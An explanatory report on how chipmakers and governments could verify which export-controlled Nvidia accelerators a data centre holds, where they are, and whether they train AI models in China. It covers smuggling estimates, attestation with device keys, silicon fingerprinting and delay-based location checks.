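# Verifying where AI chips are and whether they are training models in China

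## Export-controlled chips and the three things to be proved

US officials have alleged that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained a model at a data centre in Inner Mongolia on Nvidia chips that the United States bars from China. More generally, how could a chipmaker or a government prove which chips a data centre holds, where those chips are, and whether they are training an AI model?

### Accelerators, training and inference

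The chips at issue are accelerators, processors built for the arithmetic of AI models. Nvidia, an American company, designs the best-known ones, including the H100 and H200 of its Hopper generation and newer Blackwell chips such as the B200. People also call them GPUs because they descend from graphics processors. An AI model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, and most of the work of building or running one is multiplying big tables of numbers. An accelerator does thousands of the individual multiplications at once.

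Training sets a model's parameters from data. The developer runs a batch of text through the model, measures how badly the model predicted it, calculates how to change each parameter slightly to reduce the error, makes those changes and moves on to the next batch. Inference uses the finished model to answer requests, without changing its parameters. The same accelerator can do either job, so having a chip is weak evidence of how it is used.

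A large training run needs many chips, both to finish in a reasonable time and to hold the model in memory. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, and sustains perhaps 40% of that. A run of 3 × 10^24 operations, which is modest by the standards of 2026, would take one such chip about 240 years, or two thousand chips about six weeks. With the usual training methods, each parameter takes up roughly 16 bytes of memory, counting the parameter itself, its latest correction and the running averages that steer later corrections. A model of 500 billion parameters therefore needs about 8 terabytes during training. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the model needs about a hundred chips for memory alone. Because the chips share one model, they must exchange results at every step before the next can begin, which requires very fast links. Inference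 on a big model also takes several chips, but separate copies of the model can answer separate users without exchanging anything.

### What may go to China

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers and enforces the export controls. Since 2022 it has required a licence to send advanced accelerators to China. For most of that time it reviewed applications under a "presumption of denial", meaning that refusal was the default, and "barred" in this field refers to this licensing policy.

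The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relaxed its policy for one class of chip in January 2026. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials now judge applications case by case if the chip has a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. TPP is roughly the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H200 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a TPP near 15,800, and has a memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. It therefore qualifies, and BIS names it as an example. A B200 has a TPP of about 36,000 and a bandwidth of 8,000 gigabytes per second, so the presumption of denial still applies to it.

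The H200, a Hopper chip, is a generation old but far from obsolete. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, found that Hopper chips were the main processors in 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented GPU clusters as of December 2025.

The relaxation covers only exports from the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so a chip bound for China has to enter the United States first. There, a 25% tariff applies and an independent laboratory tests a sample from the batch. The exporter must also certify, among other things, that its shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of its shipments to American customers. The Chinese buyer has to screen anyone who would use the chips remotely.

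Licences have been a poor guide to deliveries. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies asked to sell 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China and BIS approved more than 879,000, some of them for Alibaba and Tencent. But EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the entries are marked "Approved, not shipped". Beijing, which wants its companies to depend less on American hardware, has also limited imports. In November 2026, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting its permission, according to Reuters reporting in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), while several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained around 10,000. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products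 to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, then said that the company had stopped shipping them, but gave no reason.

Export licences make smuggled chips harder to identify. A B200 in a Chinese server room is almost certainly there unlawfully, but an H200 may have been imported under a licence or smuggled in. Investigators can't tell which from the model number, so they have to identify the individual chip.

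### From factory to user

Nvidia sells some accelerators directly to the companies that will run them, but many go through intermediaries, and a chip can have four owners before it is first used. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the channels. Server builders such as Super Micro, Dell and Lenovo install the chips in servers and sell the servers. A few large distributors, including TD Synnex and Ingram Micro, supply numerous resellers, which are often small and scattered around the world.

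Diversion, the movement of a controlled chip to a place or user its export rules do not allow, can happen at each sale. It can begin close to the source. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with Super Micro, one of them an executive, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Further down the chain, a reseller can give a false destination or sell to a front company. A buyer who installed the servers in the declared country can also pack them up later and send them on, and the original exporter's books may show no sale to China.

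US export rules still apply to a chip after it is sold abroad, so a foreign reseller who diverts one is liable under them. Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what happens after a resale unless they had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert the chips. If a deal shows warning signs, they must ask questions and may not deliberately avoid the answers. But a company two sales removed from the diverter will often see no warning signs.

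In *Covert Compute*, written for C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, Kondi (2026) used public records to trace several routes. Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, as part of larger contracts that went through uncredentialed companies. Trade data also showed 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million, passing through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Kondi also examined Megaspeed, a Singapore company that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025 and whose ultimate owners may have ties to China. The Megaspeed figure is by far the largest but also the weakest evidence, because it counts imports into Southeast Asia rather than chips that went on to China.

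BIS looks for diversion using trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' own disclosures and visits to foreign customers. It can fine a foreign firm on its own authority, but an arrest requires an indictment and extradition, which the Justice Department pursues. Avellar and Grunewald think the agency's budget is too small and its technology outdated, and that even the $450 million the administration has requested for fiscal 2027 would leave a gap. Such weaknesses have led some members of Congress to back the Chip Security Act, which would require location verification for AI chips.

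### How many chips smugglers have moved

By one estimate, smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Tavenner (2026) repeats the figure in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, without giving its author or method. It is better to treat the number as an order of magnitude and look at the two models whose workings are public.

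The earlier model, from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), covers only 2024. CNAS collected news reports and sellers' advertisements. Among listings that stated the seller's stock, those for servers offered an average of about 1,200 controlled GPUs and those for loose cards about 400, which implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS called these data patchy and probably unreliable. It used the evidence in a probabilistic model, which gave a median of about 140,000 chips smuggled that year and a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. If that median and the 450,000 figure are both right, smuggling more than doubled in 2025.

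Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of computing power, published the later model in April 2026. Its researchers added up the diverted or missing chips reported in indictments and investigative journalism, and reached nearly 300,000 "H100-equivalents" by the end of 2025. After allowing for undetected smuggling, their median estimate was 660,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of all the AI computing power in China, with a 90% confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The unit measures computing power rather than the number of chips, and one B200 counts as more than two H100s by TPP. An estimate of 450,000 chips and one of 660,000 H100-equivalents could therefore describe the same hardware.

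The range is wide mostly because the share of smuggling that goes undetected is unknown. If the 300,000 documented H100-equivalents are all real and half of the total goes undetected, the true figure is 600,000. If 90% goes undetected, it is 3 million. Epoch AI's upper bound corresponds to an undetected share of about four fifths. Nobody can measure that share directly, because which cases are detected depends on the smugglers' mistakes and the investigators' interests.

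Customs statistics offer a partial check on the scale of smuggling that does not depend on anyone being caught. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Traders would create such a gap if they hid the destination from Malaysian officials but declared the goods on arrival in China. The gap could also have innocent causes, for instance if the two customs services classify a product differently or record its origin by different rules. It supports the view that smuggling is large, but it does not show which servers held restricted chips.

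### Three separate claims

Reports about chips in China tend to run together three claims that need different evidence.

- **Identity:** this is a particular chip, the individual unit that left the factory with a certain serial number.
- **Location:** the chip is in a particular place.
- **Work:** the chip is doing a particular kind of computation, such as training a model.

Any of these can be true, or provable, without the others. *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford, 2026), a commentary on the public record, cites Chinese financing documents that list up to 764 AI servers and computing modules, many of them at a data-centre complex in Shanghai, but do not identify the processors. Reporters know the model and city of the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, but those chips are in storage and are not computing anything.

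The claims an investigator must prove depend on the accusation. To show that someone exported a B200 to China without a licence, an investigator needs the chip's identity and location, and it doesn't matter whether the chip was training a model or sitting unused. For an H200, identity matters more, because only the serial number can connect the chip to a licence or show that it has none. The allegation against DeepSeek requires all three claims to hold for the same chips during the same weeks. The timing matters because a chip that was in Singapore in March can be in China by May, and a training run leaves no visible mark on the hardware afterwards.

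Avellar and Grunewald divide the subject slightly differently, into verification of location, user and use. They include identity under location, since an inspector standing at the rack can read the serial numbers. A remote verifier has to establish which chip is replying before using the reply to locate that chip. None of the three claims covers their second category, the user.

### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

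Who uses a chip matters because a Chinese company can train a model on a chip that never enters China. It can rent time on servers in a country such as Malaysia, send its data and instructions over the internet, and download the finished model. Crawford, citing press investigations, names Megaspeed and another company, Aolani, as providers of such services to Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

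For years, US export rules let Chinese companies rent advanced chips through the cloud. BIS issued an opinion in 2009 that providing computing power this way was not subject to its export regulations, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). But since November 2023, a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary has needed a licence to receive advanced chips, even if it keeps them outside China, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026). So a Chinese-owned firm in Malaysia needed a licence to buy a B200, but not to rent one from a local data centre.

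BIS narrowed that opening on 19 November 2026 with a rule that Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that work together over a network count as one. Operators that already served such customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS also extended its licence requirement for the chips themselves to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.

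Renting therefore remains lawful within limits. A data centre may offer Chinese customers up to twelve million TPP, about 760 H200s or 330 B200s, without triggering the new remote-access requirement. In a little under four months, 760 H200s could complete the run of 3 × 10^24 operations described earlier. Above that threshold, renting is lawful with a licence. Morrison Foerster considers BIS's assertions about the legal status of rentals before November 2026 contestable.

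A verifier who confirms that a B200 is in Malaysia, as its licence requires, has ruled out one kind of violation but still knows nothing about the customer using the chip. The customer's name is in the cloud provider's contracts and billing records, but it may be the name of a shell company.

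## Identifying the individual chip

An accelerator has several identifiers, some much easier to remove or copy than others. The printed serial number is the easiest. The numbers that software reports are a little harder, and the device key, a secret Nvidia stores in each chip, is much harder. Physical variation in the silicon may be even harder to copy, but the evidence for that comes from an experiment on two dozen chips.

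### Labels and reported numbers

Every Nvidia GPU has a sticker with a serial number and usually a bar code, and Nvidia (2023) publishes instructions for finding it. An inspector can read the sticker without switching the server on, but anyone can peel it off. US prosecutors allege that smugglers put an invented brand's labels on Nvidia GPUs (Department of Justice, *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*). They also allege that others moved genuine serial-number stickers onto dummy servers (Fortune, 2026).

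The board also stores the serial number electronically. An administrator can read it through the driver (the software that lets an operating system control the GPU) or through a small separate computer in the server that handles remote maintenance. Nvidia's manual for its command-line tool lists two more identifiers, a "UUID" that does not appear on any label and a 64-bit "Per Device Identifier". These help distinguish GPUs on the same board, which can share a serial number.

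Changing the sticker does not change the stored numbers, so comparing the two exposes crude relabelling. A careful operator can evade this check because the numbers arrive as unsigned text through software that the operator controls and can alter to report any number. The numbers are also not secret, so anyone who has handled a genuine chip can write down its serial number and repeat it later.

### The device key

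A device key avoids this problem because the chip can use a digital signature to show that it holds the key without revealing it. The chip signs a message with its private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature without the private key, even after seeing the chip sign a thousand other messages.

In Nvidia's chips, the key is part of the hardware, "fused onto the GPU" according to the company's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025). The most detailed outside account is *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, in which Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) pieced the design together from patents, talks and experiments on an H100. They report that Nvidia burns a unique, unchangeable key into each chip during manufacture, and that only a security processor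 inside the chip can read it. They could not determine which of two internal processors signs on the chip's behalf, because their sources disagree and Nvidia keeps most of the design private.

Other chipmakers use similar keys to prove where a product came from. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, an Infineon executive said his company installs a key at the factory so that a customer can confirm a chip's origin even without its paper trail. This is also useful for export enforcement, since a diverted chip's paper trail is usually false.

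Nvidia built its version for a different purpose, confidential computing, which protects a customer's data while a rented machine is processing it. For example, a hospital that rents GPUs from a cloud company may not want the company's staff to see patient records. Its program runs in a protected virtual machine, a part of the server that the staff cannot read, and the data travels to the GPU encrypted. Before the hospital sends anything, attestation gives it evidence that the device at the other end is a real Nvidia GPU with its protections switched on.

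### Attestation step by step

1. The verifier picks a long random number, called a nonce, and sends it to the chip as a challenge.
2. The chip assembles a report. It contains the nonce, details identifying the driver and firmware (the chip's built-in software), and 64 records of measurements. A measurement here is a hash, a short number computed from a component's contents. If anyone changes the contents, the hash changes as well.
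3. The chip signs the report, but not with the device key itself. When it starts up, it derives a second key pair, the attestation key, and uses the device key to sign a certificate for it. The private half of the attestation key then signs the report.
4. The verifier checks a chain of five certificates. Each is a signed statement that a certain public key belongs to a certain holder. The chain runs from the attestation key to the individual device, then through two intermediate Nvidia certificates to Nvidia's root certificate, which the verifier trusts from the outset.
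5. The verifier uses the public attestation key to check the signature on the report, and confirms that the nonce in the report is the one it sent.
6. The verifier compares the measurements with a list of approved values that Nvidia publishes and signs. If any of them differ, the check fails.

Gu and colleagues explain that in step 4 the upper certificates come from the driver, which an attacker might have altered. The verifier therefore replaces the root certificate it receives with its own copy. It also checks with an Nvidia server whether the company has revoked any certificate in the chain, as Nvidia might after learning that someone had stolen a key.

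The firmware check in step 6 matters for identity because firmware helps produce the report. A GPU starts only firmware that Nvidia has signed, but an old version can have a genuine signature and still contain a known security flaw. If an attacker could exploit such a flaw to control what the chip signs, a valid signature on the report would prove much less. Comparing versions and measurements lets the verifier reject firmware that Nvidia no longer approves.

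A customer can run these checks itself or send the evidence to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service, which returns a signed result, according to Nvidia's *Architecture Overview*. Ordinarily, the verifier is a program in the customer's virtual machine, on the same server as the GPU. That works for a hospital checking its own rented chip, but an export investigator can't rely on a pass reported by a program that the suspect runs. The investigator, or Nvidia acting for the investigator, has to choose the nonce and examine the signed report directly.

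### Why the challenge must be fresh

An operator in Singapore could save one signed report and then ship the chip to China. If the verifier sent no nonce, or the same one every month, the operator could keep returning the saved report with a valid signature. A new nonce each time prevents this "replay" because the saved report contains the old nonce, which the operator can't change without invalidating the signature. A 256-bit nonce has about 10^77 possible values, so a verifier that chooses at random will in practice never repeat one.

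The nonce must be unpredictable as well as new. An operator who could guess next year's nonces could have the chip sign them while it was still in Singapore, then send the chip away and submit the stored signatures when challenged.

A fresh nonce also shows that the chip signed its reply after the verifier sent the nonce and before the reply arrived. If the verifier accepts replies for an hour, a valid reply shows that the chip was working and connected at some point in that hour. Intel's attestation service, which can include Nvidia GPUs, has a similar time limit, so a nonce can expire if the check takes too long. A chip that passes on Monday may be packed for shipping on Tuesday, so the verifier has to keep checking.

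### What Hopper and Blackwell chips support

Nvidia introduced confidential computing with the Hopper generation and kept it in Blackwell, so the H100, H200 and B200 all have the hardware for attestation. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* also lists the newer Rubin chips. The confidential mode needs a suitable Intel or AMD processor in the same server. On Hopper, a protected virtual machine can use one GPU or, in certain server designs, all eight, but traffic among the eight is not encrypted. Blackwell encrypts that traffic, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur. This encryption helps keep data secret but matters little for identifying a chip, because every GPU has its own key.

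The need for the operator's cooperation is a bigger constraint, because someone has to install the software, pass the challenge to the chip and send back the report. An operator with something to hide can refuse or keep the servers off the internet. The verifier then gets no response and cannot tell whether the chip is in China, broken or in a warehouse. A missing response is useful evidence only if a licence or a law requires the owner to respond. Smugglers have not agreed to respond, and attestation cannot find chips that nobody has declared.

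### An attacker who holds the chip

Everything so far assumes that the key stays inside the chip. Nvidia designed its confidential computing to withstand software attacks and basic physical ones, such as recording the traffic between the main processor and the GPU. Nertney and Mandakolathur list "sophisticated physical attacks" as out of scope. Gu and colleagues report the same limit and say the design assumes that attacks on the inside of the chip package are highly impractical.

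That is a reasonable judgement for a cloud company, where a dishonest employee would have to tamper with a working server unnoticed. It is less reassuring for export controls, because the chip's user, whom confidential computing was meant to protect, is now on the attacker's side. A smuggler's customer owns the chip, can spend months attacking it in a private laboratory and can afford to ruin a few chips.

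Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, argue that an adversary with physical access to a chip might be able to extract its keys. They cite research on other hardware, but no case of anyone extracting the device key of an Nvidia accelerator. If someone did, an ordinary computer in Singapore could use the key to sign for a chip in China, and the verifier would see a valid attestation. An executive at Keysight, which makes test equipment, likewise told Semiconductor Engineering that someone with a processor's secrets could in theory "spoof" its identity.

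The damage might still be limited, because each chip has its own key and extracting one does not expose the others. An operator hiding ten thousand chips would have to extract ten thousand keys. Nvidia can also revoke a stolen key, but only after it learns of the theft.

Making chips resistant to the strongest attackers remains a research problem. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) say in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that such mechanisms will need protection against well-resourced actors, possibly including states. Ansari (2026) thinks, in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, that absolute protection is the wrong standard. He would settle for tamper evidence, meaning that an attack leaves signs an inspector can find, and compares this to the safeguards used by the International Atomic Energy Agency. This is a more realistic aim, but it offers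 little at a data centre that admits no inspectors, because someone has to examine the hardware to find the signs.

### Recognising a chip by its silicon

Tee and Happel propose identifying the chip by its physical variation instead. Two H200s have the same design, but manufacturing leaves small differences between them, and some of these affect the timing of their circuits. A program sensitive to this timing can turn the differences into a chip fingerprint. The method doesn't rely on a secret key, which could be stolen.

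Tee and Happel's program measures the order in which a GPU's many streaming multiprocessors, units that compute side by side, reach a shared counter. In each round, one thread (a single sequence of instructions) from each unit tries to add one to the counter and records the number it found there, so a lower number means the unit got there earlier. The order varies from chip to chip, and the record over many rounds forms the fingerprint. Earlier researchers had used a similar method, and Tee and Happel reduced the noise by adding a warm-up, letting only one thread per unit try to update the counter at a time, and periodically bringing the units back into step.

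If a chip always gave the same fingerprint, an operator could save it, send the chip away, and replay the fingerprint later, as with a fixed challenge. The program therefore takes a seed, a number that determines which threads compete and how long each waits before starting, so the same chip gives different fingerprints for different seeds. In a separate test with 8 GPUs and 16 seeds, fingerprints made with different seeds were clearly distinguishable.

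The scheme has two phases. During registration, before the chip is sold, the manufacturer runs the program on it with many random seeds and stores the results. During verification, a server sends one of the seeds, receives a fingerprint and looks for the closest match among the registered fingerprints for that seed. "Closest" means the smallest L1 distance, which is the sum of the differences between corresponding entries:

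d(a, b) = |a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|

If one fingerprint begins 4, 1, 3 and another begins 2, 1, 4, those entries contribute 2 + 0 + 1 = 3 to the distance. Fingerprints from repeated runs on one chip should be close together, and fingerprints from different chips should be far apart.

Tee and Happel tested this on 24 H200s rented through a cloud marketplace. They ran the program 10 times on each chip with each of 2 seeds, for a total of 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. For each chip and seed, they used 8 runs for registration and the other 2 for verification, then repeated the analysis with other splits. A single verification run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time (95% confidence interval 97.3% to 99.5%), compared with about 4% for guessing. Most of the failures came from occasional runs that differed a lot from others on the same chip, so they also tried taking the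 better match from a pair of runs. This identified the right chip 100% of the time, with an interval of 98.5% to 100%.

These are good results for a first attempt, and they show that software alone can distinguish chips of the same model. But 24 chips is a very small population. Among 100,000 registered chips, far more would have similar fingerprints, and Tee and Happel expect to need more runs per chip to stay accurate. Even an error rate of 1.5%, which is within the interval for paired runs, would mean 1,500 wrong identifications in a fleet of that size.

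The experiment's task was also easier than an investigator's. Every chip was already registered, so the program only had to pick the right one out of 24. The program would find a closest match even for a chip that was never registered. To reject unregistered chips, the verifier needs a maximum distance beyond which it accepts no match, and Tee and Happel do not report how often such chips would fall within that limit.

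Registration could be slow. Each seed can be used for only one challenge, because the operator can save the answer. A daily challenge for five years would use about 1,825 seeds, and at 8 runs per seed, registering a single chip would take nearly 12 hours. Weekly challenges would cut that to under two hours. Chips that Nvidia has already sold have no registered fingerprints, and the owner of a smuggled chip is unlikely to bring it in for registration.

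Nobody yet knows whether the fingerprints are stable. Temperature, age, transport and switching the power off and on could all alter the timing. Each chip in the test sat in somebody else's server, so part of its pattern might have come from that server's cooling or power supply. If so, a chip could fail the check after its owner lawfully moved it to another rack. Tee and Happel suggest registering chips under a range of conditions, or correcting for the changes.

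Security is the hardest thing to establish. The scheme fails if an attacker can predict a chip's fingerprint without running the program on that chip, perhaps by modelling the chip accurately enough. It is also vulnerable if the attacker can make the program run faster, because a verifier that infers distance from delay would then judge the chip to be closer than it is. Saving 1% of a 2.9-second run frees 29 milliseconds, which is longer than a signal takes to cross the United States. Tee and Happel developed the program by trial and error, without a detailed understanding of the chip's internals, and say that it needs to be tested by repeated attempts to break it. They also propose keeping several different programs in reserve, so that an attacker who has defeated the known ones cannot be sure of defeating the next.

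For now, the device key is the better-established identifier, and fingerprints would be most useful as a second check, because an attacker would then have to both copy the key and imitate the chip's fingerprint.

### What an identity check proves

A successful attestation proves that something holding a particular device key signed the report after the verifier sent its challenge. If that key has never left its chip, the signer was a particular, genuine Nvidia GPU that was switched on, able to communicate and running firmware that Nvidia approves.

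To connect that GPU to an export licence, an investigator needs a record linking its unique identifier to the serial number printed on the board, and another showing who bought the board. Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, the list of items in an attestation result, includes the hardware model and the identifier but not the serial number.

The list has no entry for location either, and the signature cannot reveal it, because a key gives the same signature in Texas as in Inner Mongolia. Nvidia's *Introduction* to its Remote Attestation Service says that the company collects IP addresses, the numbers that identify connections on the internet, but an operator can route a connection through another country. A server in Singapore could receive the challenge, forward it to the chip in China and pass the signed report back. The nonce would be fresh, the key genuine and the firmware approved, and the only sign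 of the detour would be the extra time it took.

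## Measuring a chip's distance from its reply time

In ping-based location verification, also called delay-based location verification, a landmark server (a trusted computer at a known location) sends the chip a challenge and times its signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives very quickly must have come from nearby. If the signal takes a detour, the extra time is enough to reveal it.

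### From delay to distance

Suppose the chip is d kilometres from the landmark. The challenge has to travel at least d kilometres to reach it, and the reply at least d kilometres to get back. If the signal's speed is at most v, each trip takes at least d/v. The chip also needs some processing time, p, to read the challenge and sign the reply. The round-trip time T, from sending the challenge to receiving the reply, is therefore at least 2d/v + p. Rearranging gives:

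d ≤ v(T − p)/2

Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre and 300 in a vacuum. Because the signal has to reach the chip and return, each millisecond left after the verifier subtracts the processing time allows for 100 kilometres of distance in fibre, or 150 in a vacuum.

The result is a maximum distance, not an estimate. It holds even if the cable bends or the reply takes a different route from the challenge, because a longer route only increases T and raises the maximum. The chip doesn't need an accurate clock, because the landmark records when it sends the challenge and when the reply arrives.

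The safe value for p is the shortest time in which the chip could possibly sign. If the verifier subtracts 5 milliseconds for signing and the operator finds a way to sign in 3, the chip could appear 200 kilometres closer than it is.

An operator can increase T by delaying the reply. Reducing T is much harder, because the chip can't start signing until the fresh nonce arrives, and neither the nonce nor the reply can travel faster than light.

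### A chip that should be in Singapore

Suppose a chip's owner declares that it is in Singapore, 50 kilometres from a landmark. If it is there, it can reply over a direct fibre link in about 0.5 milliseconds plus processing time. If it is in Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia about 4,500 kilometres away, the reply takes at least 45 milliseconds through fibre, or 30 through a vacuum. Forwarding the challenge through a computer in Singapore doesn't shorten the journey.

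If the landmark measures a reply time of 2 milliseconds after subtracting processing time, the chip is within 200 kilometres, or within 300 if the signal travels at the speed of light in a vacuum. That rules out all of China, including Ulanqab. The nearest large Chinese territory, the island of Hainan, is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply within 13 milliseconds rules out Hainan even at the vacuum speed.

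Now suppose the landmark measures 60 milliseconds. The chip could be anywhere within 6,000 kilometres, an area that includes Ulanqab, Tokyo, Mumbai and Singapore itself. It may be in China, or it may be in Singapore and replying slowly because the connection is congested or the operator is delaying the replies. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, call round-trip time "one-sided evidence" because a fast reply proves that a chip is near an approved site, but a slow reply doesn't prove that it is far away.

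A regulator can respond by making the owner responsible for a fast reply. In *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Brass and Aarne proposed a hard time limit. If a reply takes longer, the regulator treats the chip as possibly being in a restricted country and investigates. O'Gara and colleagues likewise suggest that regulators "assume the worst" when the measurements can't rule out a restricted location. Under such a rule, delaying the reply only draws attention to the chip. But the rule works only if the owner has agreed to answer and has something to lose, and the investigation still has to find out where the chip is.

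### Whether outside landmarks could place a chip in China

Each measurement gives a circle around a landmark, and the chip must be inside it. Because the landmark itself is inside the circle, a reply to a landmark in Seoul is always consistent with the chip being in Seoul. A single landmark outside China therefore cannot prove that a chip is inside China.

Several landmarks could together show that a chip is in China if their circles overlapped only on Chinese territory. A chip in Ulanqab would be about 900 kilometres from Ulaanbaatar, 1,250 from Seoul and 1,950 from Taipei. If its replies travelled to all three cities along straight fibre with no delays, the three circles would meet only at Ulanqab. But if the operator held every reply back by 10 milliseconds, each radius would grow by 1,000 kilometres. All three circles would then contain Ulaanbaatar, so the verifier could not tell whether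 the chip was in China or Mongolia.

Ordinary network delays can spoil the measurement even when the operator does nothing to interfere. IAPS gives an average round-trip time of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, which are less than 900 kilometres apart. That is slightly longer than the time between Seoul and Bratislava, which are about nine times as far apart. In 356 milliseconds, a signal at fibre speed could travel 35,600 kilometres and back. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 kilometres apart, so a reply that slow can't rule out any location.

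So outside landmarks could place a chip in China only if the routes were nearly straight and the operator did nothing to slow the replies. They might catch a careless operator. Landmarks inside China would have shorter routes, but the operator could delay those replies too, and Chinese agents could physically reach the landmark servers. IAPS cites research in which an attacker who manipulated a third of the landmarks moved the estimated position by about 700 kilometres.

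### Taking the measurement

A later, unsigned document, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, gives the most detailed procedure. The chip first contacts one landmark, which checks the chip's identity and passes its internet address to other landmarks near the declared location. Each landmark then sends the chip a series of challenges, typically 20, and keeps the shortest round-trip time. Congestion can only lengthen a trip, so the shortest time is the closest to the minimum that distance allows. The landmarks combine their results, and the verifier repeats the process over hours or days before flagging a chip.

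An accelerator usually can't run this exchange on its own, so the main processor in its server handles the messages. The accelerator still has to do the signing, because if the main processor could produce the signatures, the landmarks would measure the distance to a server and the accelerator could be somewhere else.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes tamper-resistant chips that can enforce rules themselves, suggests that the chip could instead time the landmark's reply. The chip could then certify that it is in a permitted area without revealing its exact location. Current accelerators could not be trusted to do this, because the owner might interfere with the chip's clock or its calculation.

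Either way, the chip has to be installed and online. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the method can't detect diversion during shipping or storage, when many smuggled chips disappear.

### Indirect routes and the choice of speed

Internet traffic follows routes set by commercial arrangements between network operators, and these routes are often indirect. IAPS describes a message from Moscow to New York that went through St Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki. It travelled 11,050 kilometres between cities 7,500 kilometres apart.

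IAPS also works through two examples using real network timings and a landmark in Osaka. A message from Tokyo took 4.665 milliseconds one way, so at fibre speed it came from at most 933 kilometres away. China's nearest point is roughly 960 kilometres from Osaka, so a chip in Tokyo would narrowly pass. A message from Shanghai took 24.24 milliseconds, which gives a limit of 4,848 kilometres, about three and a half times the true distance. That limit extends far into China, so a chip in Shanghai would fail, but so would a chip in Tokyo with an equally slow connection.

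The Tokyo result depends on the assumed speed. At 300 kilometres per millisecond, the speed of light in a vacuum, the limit grows to 1,400 kilometres. That takes in part of north-eastern China, so the chip fails even though it is where its owner says. After some experiments with real timings, IAPS thought that using this speed might wrongly fail chips in more than half of cases. In this example, a landmark in Tokyo would solve the problem.

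Sites close to a border leave much less room for error. A forum post, *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location*, calculates that a location 385 kilometres from the Chinese border would need a round trip of no more than 3.85 milliseconds in fibre or 2.56 in a vacuum. It also notes that real cables may take longer routes than a straight line.

Calibrating the landmarks can make the circles smaller. The landmarks measure the delays to one another, and because their positions are known, each measurement pairs a delay with a distance. The unsigned *Location Verification for AI Chips* proposes a curve that lies above about 95% of these points. The verifier uses it to convert a delay into the greatest distance that ordinary traffic is likely to have covered. This is more precise than using the speed of light, but the curve is not a physical limit. About 5% of the calibration measurements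 already exceed it, and an operator with an unusually good connection could exceed it deliberately.

### Whether an operator can speed up the reply

Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, writes that attackers can add delay but not remove it. Avellar and Grunewald say that attackers could also reduce the delay with "dark fibre", spare cable that a company leases for its own use. Which claim is right depends on how the distance is calculated. A message on a private line avoids congestion and detours, so it can arrive sooner than a curve calibrated on ordinary traffic predicts, making the chip seem closer than it is. It can't beat a limit that already assumes signals travel at 200 kilometres per millisecond. To do that, the operator would need radio or laser links through air or space, where signals travel at close to 300 kilometres per millisecond. Nothing can beat a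 limit based on the speed of light in a vacuum.

Leasing a private dark-fibre line is affordable over short distances. IAPS estimates the cost at $100 to $1,500 per mile per month, or $7,800 to $117,000 a month between Gdansk in Poland and the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad. At the same rates, a line from Singapore to Ulanqab would cost roughly $280,000 to $4.2 million a month, and the reply would still take 45 milliseconds. Dark fibre is therefore mainly a problem near borders, where a few milliseconds decide the result. Network records can sometimes expose it, because the route a message took may not match its travel time.

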